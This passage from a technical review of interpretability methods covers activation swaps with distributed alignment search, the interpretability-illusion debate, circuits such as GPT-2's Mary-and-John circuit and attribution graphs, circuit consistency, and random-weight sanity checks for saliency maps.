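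A failed steering test is also hard to interpret. In the AxBench benchmark, linear probes detected concepts well but steered models poorly, so a model may use a concept even if steering along the probe's direction has little effect.

### Swapping one variable between two inputs

An interchange intervention uses activation patching to test a prediction about the network's output. The researcher writes a causal model, a short program with named variables that might describe what the network computes. She then replaces one variable's value in the program, and the activations thought to represent it in the network, with those from a second input, and checks whether the program and the network give the same answer.

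Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) explain the idea with a tiny network in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. The program computes "p and q", with one variable for p and another for q. The network, with 1 for true and 0 for false, computes

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

and answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. It is right on all four possible inputs. Now take an input with p false and q true, where h = (−0.34, 0.94), and a second input with both true, where h = (0.60, 1.28). If the program takes p from the second input, its answer changes to "true". If h₁ were the network's variable for p, replacing h₁ should have the same effect. But 0.60 + 0.94 is only 1.54, so the network still answers "false".

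The program correctly describes the network, but neither hidden unit represents p alone, because each mixes p with q. The combination 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ equals p. Replacing only the component of the activation along that direction gives (0.60, 1.28), and the network outputs "true", as the program predicts.

In a real model, nobody knows the right direction in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to look for a direction, or a subspace of several directions, where swaps produce the answers the program predicts. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps for which the program and the network give the same answer. In the basic method someone has to choose the number of dimensions, but a later version, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns it too.

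Swapping activations between inputs is a much stricter test than probing, because the researcher has to predict the result of each swap. Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to judge whether two pairs of items were both matched or both mismatched. Distributed alignment search (DAS) found variables for "the first pair matches" and "the second pair matches" with 100% accuracy.

Even a perfect score can be misleading. In a second experiment, a language model had to decide whether one sentence implies another, where the sentences differed in a single word. DAS again reached 100%, this time with a variable for whether the first word implies the second, as "dog" implies "mammal". But the subspace stored the identities of the two words rather than the relation between them. Swapping both words also swaps the relation, so the test could not distinguish between storing the words and storing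 the relation.

### Supervised directions, SAE features and neurons compared

MIB, a benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, has one track for circuits and another for locating single variables. Each task in the second track comes with a causal model and with pairs of prompts that separate its variables. For multiple-choice questions, the causal model first finds the position of the right answer and then reads off the letter at that position. The second prompt in a pair can differ from the original in both the order of the answers and their letters. If a researcher swaps in the position from the second prompt, the language model should give the letter at that position in the original prompt, whereas if she swaps in the letter itself, it should give the letter from the second prompt.

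The researchers compared DAS with three methods that start from ready-made units: neurons (here the single coordinates of the activation vector), principal components, and SAE features from public dictionaries. For these, they trained a mask that picks the units whose replacement best matches the causal model. The SAEs were therefore unsupervised, but the choice of features was not. As a baseline, they replaced the whole vector. The results for Llama-3.1 8B, in percent, are the average over all layers and then the best layer:

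| Method | Position of the answer, science questions | Position of the answer, colour questions | Continent of a city | Carried 1 in addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 74 / 84 | 77 / 91 | 75 / 83 | 54 / 65 |
| Neurons | 69 / 82 | 66 / 73 | 68 / 80 | 47 / 58 |
| Principal components | 72 / 83 | 53 / 74 | 62 / 74 | 37 / 56 |
| SAE features | 55 / 67 | 58 / 65 | 64 / 72 | 38 / 55 |
| Whole vector | 47 / 72 | 46 / 68 | 53 / 62 | 35 / 45 |

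On all four variables, DAS did best and SAE features did worse than plain neurons. The pattern in Gemma-2 2B was similar, except on addition. DAS's advantage over neurons suggests that the variables mostly lie along directions that mix many neurons. SAEs are designed to find such directions, so it is more surprising that their features don't beat neurons.

DAS has an advantage because it learns its directions from the same causal model that the benchmark uses for scoring, so Mueller and colleagues treat it as an upper target for unsupervised methods. The questions about cities offer some protection against directions that merely change the output, because in half of the tests the prompt asks about something other than the swapped attribute, and the answer should stay the same. Replacing the whole vector does badly here because it changes everything about the city.

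No method convincingly found the carried 1 in addition. Replacing the model's representation of the carry in "17 + 25" with the one from "30 + 47", where nothing is carried, should change the answer from 42 to 32. Gemma's scores were no better than chance, and Llama's were only slightly encouraging. The models may not add by carrying, or they may store the carry in a form that no linear method can isolate.

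### A direction that works for the wrong reason

DAS trains a direction to change the output, so the training may create the effect it appears to find. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. Suppose x is 0 in the small network, and a researcher swaps in activations from an input where x is 1. Replacing both h₁ and h₂ does not change the output, since h₂ is 0 on both inputs and the output does not depend on h₁. But replacing the activation only along (0.71, 0.71, 0) gives h = (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the output becomes 1, as if x had changed.

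Makelov and colleagues call h₁ disconnected and h₂ dormant. The two inputs differ in h₁, and a swap along the mixed direction adds half of that difference to h₂, which can affect the output. A search that rewards only the right change in output therefore gives h₃ no advantage over this direction.

They found a similar case in GPT-2 small, on the sentences about Mary and John. The variable was whether the repeated name comes first or second in the opening clause. They ran DAS on the hidden activations of an MLP block in layer 8, which earlier research had not found to play a significant part in the task. The block's output matrix turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least three quarters of the dimensions have no effect on its output, which leaves plenty of room for disconnected directions. For comparison, they also ran DAS on the residual stream after the same layer. The figures give the average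 percentage by which each swap reduced the logit difference in favour of the right name:

| What the researchers swapped | MLP block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7 | 140.7 |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 127.5 |
| The whole activation | −8 | 123.6 |

In the MLP block, most of the effect depends on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself, and swapping the whole activation slightly helps the right answer. DAS could find a direction with a stronger effect after the researchers replaced the block's weights with random numbers. In the residual stream, all three swaps give fairly similar results. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream safer because everything computed at a token position passes through it, so earlier components cannot bypass the patch.

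They report the same problem with facts in GPT-2 XL, where a swap can make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They also show that such swaps are closely related to a method that edits facts by changing one weight matrix, which may explain why fact editing sometimes succeeds in layers that do not seem to store the fact.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They point out that even h₃, a direction that everyone agrees the small network uses, can fail the test. This direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). When x is 1 and the swapped-in value is 5, a swap along h₃ gives an output of 5, but a swap using only the second part gives 1.8.

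This calculation depends on the length of the second part, which is only 0.45. Makelov and colleagues describe swapping along the subspace that this part spans, which requires first rescaling it to length 1. The output is then 5 again, and h₃ passes the test. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger, but in this network rescaling removes the discrepancy. The illusory direction also passes the rescaled test, because it leaves the same second part. The network has only one output, so it is too simple to show whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues note that rotating the hidden units would exchange the roles of the faithful and illusory directions.

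The second disagreement is about the size of the effect. The swap in the MLP block made GPT-2 choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues read as a failure to find anything. In their replication, they got about 4%, compared with 70% for the residual stream. They also object to measuring the effect as a percentage reduction in the logit difference. If a model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and the swap lowers it to 0.5025, the reduction is about 50%, even though the probability has barely changed.

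The warning about the measure is fair, but GPT-2 clearly favored the right name. Its average logit difference was about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1, and a 46.7% reduction would lower those odds to roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues add that several components often contribute to one signal, so three effects of this size would together change the answer.

Wu and colleagues have a stronger case on the factual experiment, in which DAS learned a direction from a single pair of facts and was tested on the same pair. That direction may do no more than make the model give the other answer. The objection doesn't apply to the Mary-and-John experiment, where the test sentences had new names and templates.

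The two groups largely agree on the measurements but disagree about what counts as a discovery. Wu and colleagues would regard a confirmed case as evidence of hidden causal structure, which is reasonable if the question is how someone could control the model. The result for the whole MLP activation matters more for understanding how the model handles ordinary sentences, and it suggests that the MLP does not pass on the position of the repeated name.

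### When a part has more effect than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) generalise that comparison in *Whose Effect Is It?*. They prove that if one splits an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of swapping each part sum to the effect of swapping the whole, to first order. In the small network, as x goes from 0 to 1, the illusory direction contributes 1, the direction (0.71, −0.71, 0) contributes −1, and h₃ contributes 1, giving the correct total of 1. A part can therefore have more effect than the whole only if the other parts together move the output in the opposite direction.

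Training can lead DAS to such parts. With the usual cross-entropy loss, a larger effect on the output keeps lowering the loss until the model is certain of the new answer. In six small models tested on film reviews, the directions DAS learned just before the output had 2.0 to 4.8 times the effect of swapping the whole activation. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the effect of changing the whole input, most of the excess effect disappeared. Deeper inside the models, ordinary DAS also changed the output at places where swapping the whole activation had no significant effect.

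Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend always reporting the effect of the whole swap alongside that of the learned direction. Even the good direction in GPT-2's residual stream has a slightly larger effect than the whole swap, 140.7% against 123.6%. The comparison does not establish whether such an excess is an illusion, and the theory is only approximate inside the network. They tested only swaps, so their numbers do not carry over to steering.

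### Whether SAE features escape the objection

SAEs are trained to reconstruct activations, whether or not later layers use the features they learn. Suppose the small network's first unit held some other property z, so that h = (z, 0, x), and the output still ignored that unit. To reconstruct h, an SAE would need a feature for z as much as one for x. The z feature would detect z perfectly, but deleting it would not change the output. The old objection to probes therefore also applies to SAE features.

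*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested whether a model uses the direction found by a probe that separates true from false statements. It broke the direction down into SAE features and switched off different groups of them. The features most closely aligned with the probe were not necessarily the ones that drove the model's answers. Choosing features with the help of their activations flipped the model's behaviour nearly three times as often, but still in only 17.6% of cases. Wu and colleagues cite a similar finding about neurons in GPT-2 XL that GPT-4 had described. Neurons that correlated strongly with the described concept could have little or no effect on tasks involving it.

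One advantage of SAEs over DAS is that SAE training does not use the effects of interventions, so it cannot join a disconnected direction to a dormant one to produce a larger effect. Researchers lose some of this protection when they search thousands of features for those with the largest effect on the output.

An attribution score does indicate whether the model uses a feature. The gradient for the z feature is 0, for example, so its score is also 0. But that information comes from the gradient, which TCAV applied to probe directions before anyone trained an SAE on a language model. Similarly, the evidence that the model planned its rhyming couplet came from altering the "rabbit" feature rather than from finding it active.

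## What a circuit adds to a list of important components

A circuit that comes straight out of a ranking method is hardly different from a saliency map. Such a circuit can be made by scoring a model's attention heads, keeping the twenty highest and drawing lines between them. The ranking shows which heads matter but not what they do. A saliency map has a similar limitation, since it highlights the words that matter without explaining why.

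In the best-studied cases, a circuit claim specifies which components pass information to which others and what role each one plays, and it predicts the results of interventions that the researchers did not use to find the circuit.

Two small networks show what the connections add. Each has two components, a and b, and an input x that is 1 in the original case and 0 in the counterfactual one.

Chain: a = x, b = a, y = b

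Product: a = x, b = x, y = a × b

Patching either a or b lowers y from 1 to 0 in both networks, so a saliency map over the components would look the same for both. The networks differ when a researcher patches a while holding b at its original value. In the chain, y stays at 1 because a affects the output only through b, but in the product, y falls to 0. A researcher could predict this difference from a diagram of the connections but not from a list of scores.

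Olah and colleagues treated features as the parts of a circuit. Researchers who study language models often use whole attention heads instead. In those circuits, two heads are connected when the later one reads something the earlier one added to the residual stream.

### Curve detectors rebuilt by hand

The clearest early case comes from InceptionV1, the image classifier with families of curve detectors. Researchers disagreed at the time about whether a network's neurons track properties that people can put into words. *Curve Detectors*, an article from the same project as *Zoom In*, explains that curves made a good test case because curve detectors are only a modest step beyond edge detectors, which most researchers accept exist in a network's first layer. Artificial curves are also easy to generate, so researchers can test a neuron on curves of any radius and orientation.

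In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out from the weights how InceptionV1 builds its curve detectors. They followed the connections back through the earlier layers, where families of neurons for edges and lines feed into the curve family. Olah then used the main ideas to build a curve-detecting network without training it or copying weights from InceptionV1. He wrote a small program that filled in the weights of hundreds of artificial neurons over five layers.

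When the team showed artificial curves to both networks, the handmade neurons responded roughly as the natural ones did across a range of radii and orientations. They were less robust than the natural ones to changes in colour and texture, so the handwritten weights leave out part of what the natural neurons do.

Nobody could have built this network from a saliency map, which shows the pixels that excite a curve detector but not which weights to write in the layers below. Building the network also tests whether the proposed steps are enough to produce the behaviour, which switching neurons off does not. The experiment cannot prove by itself that InceptionV1 follows the same steps, since different weights might detect curves equally well. The evidence that it does comes from InceptionV1's own weights.

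*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers and found additional curve detectors that had not been visible in any single neuron. These fill gaps in the known family of curve detectors. The autoencoders also split some neurons that respond to several unrelated things into simpler features. The original account of how curve detectors work may still be right, but its circuit was made of single neurons and so was missing some of the detectors.

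### The circuit for Mary and John

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, attempted something similar for the sentence about Mary and John. GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3% of such sentences, and the average difference is 3.56. Their explanation consists of 26 attention heads in seven groups.

Wang and colleagues relied mainly on interventions rather than on reading the weights. They worked backwards from the output with path patching, a form of activation patching that replaces a head's output only along chosen routes through the model. For example, patching only the direct route from a head to the logits measures what the head contributes, excluding its effects through later heads. They took the replacement activations from runs on the same sentences with three unrelated names substituted in.

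Three heads in layers 9 and 10 had a large positive effect through the direct route. At the last token they attended mostly to "Mary", so Wang and colleagues suspected that these heads copy whatever name they attend to. To test this, they passed the vectors for many names through each head's weights. The input name was among the top five outputs in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This test did not depend on the patching experiments that had identified the heads.

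The researchers next asked why these name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". Using path patching, they found four heads in layers 7 and 8 that attend from the last token to the second "John". When they patched the route from these heads to the name movers, the name movers shifted some of their attention to the first "John". By repeating the procedure, they found earlier heads that detect that "John" is repeated.

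| Group | Where it attends in the example | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | From the word after the first "John" back to "John" | Record which word came before |
| Duplicate-token heads | From the second "John" to the first | Signal that the name is repeated, and where |
| Induction heads | From the second "John" to the word after the first | Send the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | From the last word to the second "John" | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
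| Name movers | From the last word to "Mary" | Raise the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name movers | From the last word to "Mary" | Lower the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name movers | Varies from head to head | Take over if the name movers are off |

The "S" in S-inhibition stands for the subject of the second clause, here "John". These heads could pass the name movers either the name to avoid or the position to avoid. Wang and colleagues found that both signals matter but that the position matters more. They then predicted that the position comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Giving those heads' outputs a false position lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the names but keeping the positions had less than 8% of that effect. No one could have predicted this kind of result from a list of important heads, because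 it concerns the information that one group of heads passes to another.

Wang and colleagues speculate that the negative name mover heads make the model less confident, which limits the penalty in training when its answer is wrong.

#### Backup heads

To check whether they had missed anything, the researchers switched off all three name movers at once. They expected the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had taken over, and the researchers added the eight with the strongest effect to the circuit. Four of these had already behaved much like name movers before the intervention. The other four had divided their attention between the names or attended to "John".

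The researchers guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so encourages it to develop backup components. They did not know whether other models and tasks would show the same effect. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) notes that Tom McGrath and colleagues described a similar "hydra effect" in 2023, in which removing an important head or a whole layer leads another component to compensate.

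Backup heads are a case of redundancy, and methods that score one component at a time on the intact model tend to miss them.

#### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The researchers tested the whole circuit by replacing the activations of everything outside it with average values. They measured faithfulness as the gap between the full model's logit difference and the circuit's. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the full model's 3.56.

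A circuit can be faithful and still leave out half of the mechanism. Suppose a model has two identical sub-circuits, either of which is enough to produce the answer. A circuit that includes only one of them will get a perfect faithfulness score. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested completeness by removing the same heads from both the circuit and the full model. If the circuit is complete, the two should still behave alike. In the example, removing the known sub-circuit would leave nothing in the circuit, while the full model would still produce the answer using the other copy.

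The circuit passed this test when random heads or whole groups were removed. But a search for the worst set of heads found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's whole logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several groups and were hard to interpret. So the circuit leaves out something that matters when certain combinations of heads are removed.

The researchers also tested minimality, meaning that every head in the circuit is needed. For each head, they looked for a set of other heads whose removal would make its contribution visible. With its set removed, removing each head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value, which is a low threshold.

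A simpler circuit, used for comparison, had no backup or negative heads and fewer heads of some other kinds, yet its faithfulness gap was only 0.1. Faithfulness alone would not have favoured the more detailed circuit. Completeness tests with random heads and whole groups of heads did show that the simpler circuit was incomplete, although the worst-case search found similarly large failures in both circuits.

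The circuit also leaves out the MLP blocks. Removing any one of them except the first did little harm, but removing all the blocks after the first made the model unable to do the task. The circuit therefore explains how attention heads route the names, but not what the MLP blocks contribute.

#### A prediction about new sentences

If the model picks out "Mary" because only "John" is repeated, then repeating "Mary" too should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence in the middle of the prompt, such as one saying that Mary had a good day. The model then rated the wrong name as more likely in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. The error rate was only 0.4% when the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, so the added length did not cause the increase.

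The prediction was right, but it tests only part of the circuit claim. Someone who had guessed that GPT-2 avoids repeated names would have made the same prediction without knowing about any attention heads. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people could have found these sentences without the circuit. They also found that the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" in the new sentences, a behavior that their description of the circuit did not cover.

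Zhang and colleagues report that the ten heads ranked highest by the paraphrase-based method in *Beyond Patching* all belong to the known circuit, which confirms part of it by a different method. They also cite evidence that circuits found with one fixed sentence template do not always generalize to other wordings. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues found that some of the heads that directly affect the answer did not attend to either name, so the next larger model in the family may work differently.

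### Attribution graphs

Wang and colleagues needed a long series of separate experiments to find their circuit. In 2025, Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs in *Circuit Tracing*. Their method draws the connections automatically, one prompt at a time, and uses features instead of whole heads as the parts. They applied it to an 18-layer language model.

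The method begins by replacing the model's MLP blocks with transcoders. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it takes the input to an MLP block and tries to produce the block's output instead of rebuilding the input:

MLP(x) ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

Each f is the activation of one feature, each d is the direction that the feature writes to the residual stream, and b is a constant. In a cross-layer transcoder, the version Ameisen and Lindsey's group used, a feature can also write to the outputs of all later MLP blocks. The advantage, according to *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026), is that a single feature with effects in ten layers can represent information that persists through all ten, whereas ordinary transcoders may use ten separate features.

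Next, the researcher runs the model on a prompt and freezes the other nonlinear parts at the values they take there. These are the attention patterns, meaning how much each head attends to each token, and the divisors in layer normalisation. The researcher adds any difference between a transcoder's output and the real MLP output as an error term, so the substitute model's output matches the original's on this prompt.

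The effect of one feature on another is now a matter of multiplication and addition. A feature writes a vector to the residual stream, the frozen attention heads copy fixed fractions of it to other positions, and a later feature reads the result. The strength of the connection is

strength = a × (d · Je)

where a is the earlier feature's activation, d is the direction it writes, and e is the direction that the later feature reads. The matrix J describes what the frozen parts of the model do to a vector on the way. Suppose a is 4, d is (1, 0.5), e is (1, −1), and the only frozen part on the route is a head that halves the vector. The product in brackets is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25, so the connection has a strength of 1.

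In this linear model, 0.25 is the gradient of the later feature's input with respect to the earlier feature's activation. The strength is therefore activation times gradient, which is the old saliency formula with a baseline of zero. One advantage of the linear model is that the gradient stays constant between the baseline and the actual value, so the routes between two features don't saturate and the contributions to a feature's input add up exactly.

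The features themselves are still not linear. If other sources contribute −0.2 in the example, the later feature's input and activation are both 0.8. Removing the earlier feature would lower the input to −0.2, but the activation would fall only to 0 because it cannot be negative. The actual effect is therefore 0.8, not the 1 that the earlier feature contributed to the input. Such differences can add up over several layers.

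The finished graph contains the active features, the error terms, the input tokens and the possible next tokens. Software then prunes it to a readable size. Palit and colleagues, for example, kept the features that account for 80% of the effect on the output and the connections that account for 95% of what remained. A person or a language model labels the features and groups similar ones. Users of the open-source library circuit-tracer can then set features to any value and see how the output changes, according to its page, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*.

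Most of the evidence for a circuit comes from interventions. Without them, an attribution graph is a large set of saliency scores for a substitute model, with added connections and labels that suggest roles. The original model may compute the same output in another way. Altering a feature in the original model and getting the predicted result, as in the rhyme planning experiment, provides evidence about the original model.

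#### What the substitute leaves out

Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph shows what a head copied but not why it attended to that token. This would be a serious gap for the sentence about Mary and John, because the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend. An attribution graph would treat the name movers' attention to "Mary" as fixed and omit the step that turned it away from "John". A reader might conclude that the model just copies "Mary" and miss the hard part of the task, which is choosing between the two names.

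Whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce goes into the error terms, which have no interpretation. Transcoder features can also have the faults of autoencoder features, such as absorption. Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a set of reading notes on the Anthropic research, reports that only about a quarter of prompts gave a satisfying insight and that features that suppress an output are hard to read in a graph. If that figure is right, the published examples show the method at its best. Researchers from five organisations, including Anthropic, EleutherAI and Google DeepMind, have since replicated and extended the work in a joint review by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues.

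### Tracing a probe's score

An ordinary attribution graph explains why the model favours a particular next token. Suppose a harassment report quotes an abusive message, and the model correctly predicts that the platform "removed" it. A graph for "removed" may reveal little about how the model recognised the abuse. A linear probe could show that the model recognised it, but not how.

Concept-Targeted Attribution, which Palit and colleagues presented in August 2026, combines the two methods. It builds the same kind of graph but traces a probe's score instead of a token's logit. The researchers trained probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness, using the difference in means between 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative examples. For each concept they chose the layer where the score rises most steeply, because later layers may only carry the information forward.

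For each of 50 prompts per concept, they then built one graph for the probe's score and one for the next token. They removed the features that appeared only in the probe's graph, only in the token's graph, or in both. Each cell after the first column of numbers gives the probe's new score and the share of prompts where the predicted token changed.

| Model and concept | Original score | Probe-only features removed | Token-only features removed | Shared features removed |
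|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 / 0% | 101.8 / 100% | 36.5 / 38% |
| Gemma-2-2B, sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1 / 0% | 28.7 / 100% | 0.6 / 30% |
| Gemma-2-2B, reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4 / 0% | −20.9 / 92% | −11.2 / 17% |
| Gemma-2-2B, truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 / 25% | 41.8 / 100% | 2.9 / 67% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, toxicity | 0.43 | −0.10 / 0% | 0.43 / 100% | 0.67 / 78% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, sentiment | −0.47 | 2.40 / 0% | −0.48 / 100% | 0.45 / 25% |
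| Llama-3.2-1B, reasoning | 0.60 | 0.39 / 0% | 0.57 / 100% | −0.33 / 58% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, truthfulness | 0.11 | 0.11 / 0% | 0.09 / 100% | 0.08 / 17% |

In Gemma, removing about 190 probe-only features cut the toxicity score by 60% without changing any tokens, while removing about 350 token-only features changed every token and barely moved the score. Two saliency maps would have shown that the lists differ, but the interventions also show that the difference has the predicted consequences.

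The separation is much weaker for truthfulness. Removing the probe-only features lowered the score by less than a third and changed a quarter of the tokens, and most of the score depended on shared features. In Llama, the truthfulness probe was right only 55.2% of the time, and its graph had only about 11 probe-only features. Removing them had no effect, but with such a poor probe there was little to explain. The sentiment score in Llama moved from −0.47 to 2.40. Palit and colleagues describe this as a reduction in the score's size, but it ended up about five times as far from zero, with the opposite sign.

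Palit and colleagues conclude that "knowing and saying" use separate circuits. This is too strong even for toxicity, because about 166 of the roughly 356 features in the probe's graph were also in the token's graph, and removing these shared features lowered the toxicity score the most. The probe-only features are by definition those with little estimated effect on the token, so the experiment mainly confirms that the estimates are accurate. The researchers also did not compare these results with the effect of removing the same number of random features. The model might still use the toxicity information later, for example in determining whether it refuses a request, so one unchanged token does not show that the information has no effect on its output.

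More practically, these graphs can show what a probe has picked up, which the probe's accuracy would not reveal. Two features in the first layer, which respond to insults and expletives, accounted for much of the toxicity score. The most informative sentiment feature responded equally to good and bad film reviews, so it seems to detect film reviews in general. A feature that appeared in 71 graphs for reasoning questions, and in none for simple recall, responded to comparisons such as "formal or casual", so it was a marker of how the questions were worded.

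### Several circuits for one behaviour

If two very different circuits pass the same tests, neither can be the only explanation of the model's behaviour. Chen and colleagues looked for such pairs in GPT-2. They used an optimisation method to find a small set of connections that could do a task with every other connection set to zero. They then searched again with a penalty for reusing those connections.

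On sentences of the Mary-and-John type, Chen and colleagues found one circuit with 1,158 connections and another with 1,289. Both gave the right name every time, but they shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of all the connections in either. Chen and colleagues describe this overlap as close to chance, although two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46. After 20 searches, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit. The low overlap does not depend on the penalty, since 20 searches without it, from different random starting points, produced circuits with only 20 connections in common. Other tasks gave similar results.

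They also found a circuit with just three connections that chose the right name 86.7% of the time. It runs from the input to the first MLP block, then to head 7 in layer 10, then to the output. Surprisingly, that head is one of the two that Wang and colleagues had classed as negative name movers, because it works against the right answer in the full model.

A likely explanation is that the head behaves differently in isolation. In the three-connection circuit, it receives information about what to copy but none about where to attend, so it probably spreads its attention evenly over the sentence. It then lowers the logit of every name in the sentence. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so the head lowers the logit of "John" more, leaving "Mary" with the higher logit. In the full model, the head attends mainly to "Mary" and lowers that name's logit. If so, the three connections can do the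 task, but in a different way from the full model.

This weakens Chen and colleagues' broader claim that the alternative circuits are all active in normal operation. Their tests show that each circuit can choose the right name when everything else is set to zero, but not that the full model uses it. The search rewards any set of connections that gives the right answer, so it can find combinations that work only in isolation, much as a search for directions can combine a disconnected direction with a dormant one.

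Stricter requirements make the circuits more alike. Chen and colleagues also tested Edge Pruning, which fills in the removed connections with counterfactual activations. When they rewarded circuits only for the right answer, different runs shared 35 of 644 connections. When they required circuits to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token, the runs shared 226 of 787. Another automated method showed a similar difference between baselines. Changing the arbitrary order in which it examined the heads left 4% of the connections in common when it used zeros, and 29% when it used counterfactual activations.

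Even 29% is far from a unique circuit, so researchers would be safer writing that they have found "a circuit" for a task than "the circuit", and stating what they required of it. But finding another set of connections that can pick out "Mary" does not undo the more detailed evidence about GPT-2, because Wang and colleagues measured what the name movers do while the rest of the model is running.

### Circuits across examples and tasks

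A useful circuit should also recur across examples of a task and differ from the circuits for unrelated tasks. Li and Subramani measured both properties. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the highest-scoring 10% of components. The task's circuit consisted of the components that were in the top 10% for at least half of the examples. Consistency is the share of an example's top components that belong to the task's circuit. Specificity is how much more accuracy falls when a task's own circuit is removed than when another task's is. The table gives median consistency and average specificity.

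| | Heads and MLP blocks | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Consistency, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks were consistent but hardly specific, while circuits of neurons were specific but inconsistent. For most tasks, removing a circuit of heads and MLP blocks did more harm than removing a random set of the same size and composition, so its components do matter, but they seem to matter for almost every task. The neuron circuits also had exceptions. For example, removing the one for the Mary-and-John task did not change accuracy on that task.

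Using features from sparse autoencoders instead of neurons did not solve the problem in a preliminary test on Gemma-2-2B. The feature circuits were about as specific as the neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent. Some of this inconsistency may be harmless. Science questions about metals and about planets require different knowledge, so the model would probably use different neurons and features for them even if it follows the same steps.

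These results support the sceptic's view of circuits that come from a ranking alone. If removing the "addition circuit" lowers accuracy on science questions as much as on addition, the name is misleading. Editing a circuit's components to change one behaviour is also likely to harm others. Addition was a partial exception. Components that belonged to every addition example's circuit but not to another task's circuit were fairly specific, and removing them eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

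A component that serves many tasks can still have a definite role. Li and Subramani mention Jack Merullo and colleagues, who found earlier that in GPT-2 medium, the circuit for the Mary-and-John task shares 78% of its heads with the circuit for a task about coloured objects. Merullo's group took this to suggest that the two tasks share an algorithm. A head that copies whatever it attends to would be useful for both tasks.

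But tasks can also share components that only do general processing. In Llama-3.2-3B, Li and Subramani found 17 components that belonged to the circuits of all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks, and one of the three attention heads mostly attended to the marker at the beginning of the text, which carries no information about any particular task. To tell a shared step from general processing, a researcher has to work out what the component does and test it, as Wang and colleagues did when they passed names through the name movers' weights.

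## Random controls and tests with known answers

A heat map that covers the right object, a probe with high accuracy and a feature with a sensible label can each result from the pictures, labels or text used in the analysis rather than from what the model learned. To check for this with a random control, the researcher removes what the model learned, for example by replacing its weights with random numbers, and repeats the analysis. If the new result looks just as good, the original result is not evidence about what the model learned. Makelov and colleagues ran a control of this kind by giving an MLP block random weights, and found that their search for a direction worked even better.

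Researchers can also train a model so that they know what it relies on, then check whether a method finds it.

### Saliency maps from untrained networks

In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed two random controls for saliency maps. In one, they replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the new maps with the originals. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of those labels. This network cannot have learned which features distinguish a handwritten 3 from other digits, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

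Plain gradient maps changed in these tests, but guided backpropagation still produced crisp outlines of the object after the later layers had been randomized. The group later found a bug in its guided-backpropagation experiments and reran them, but reported the same conclusions.

The maps that survived randomisation closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness. Such a filter highlights a bird's outline without using a classifier, but someone who sees that outline in a saliency map will readily believe that the classifier looked at the bird.

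A network with a single random three-by-three filter shows how this can happen. The network applies the filter at every position in the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient for a pixel then depends only on which of the nine filter positions covering it gave a positive result. In a patch of even sky, every pixel has the same surroundings, so every pixel has the same gradient. At the edge of a roof, the surroundings change and the gradient usually changes too, so the map outlines the roof even though the filter is random.

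Methods that multiply the gradient by the input can produce maps that look good even if the gradient is pure noise. Black pixels still score 0 and bright pixels get larger scores, positive or negative, so the shape of a white digit on a black background remains visible.

### Whether the test depends on the images

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that guided backpropagation may have failed the sanity check because of the images used. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a random network's map may highlight it, and a trained network's map should too. The two maps would then look alike even if the method worked perfectly.

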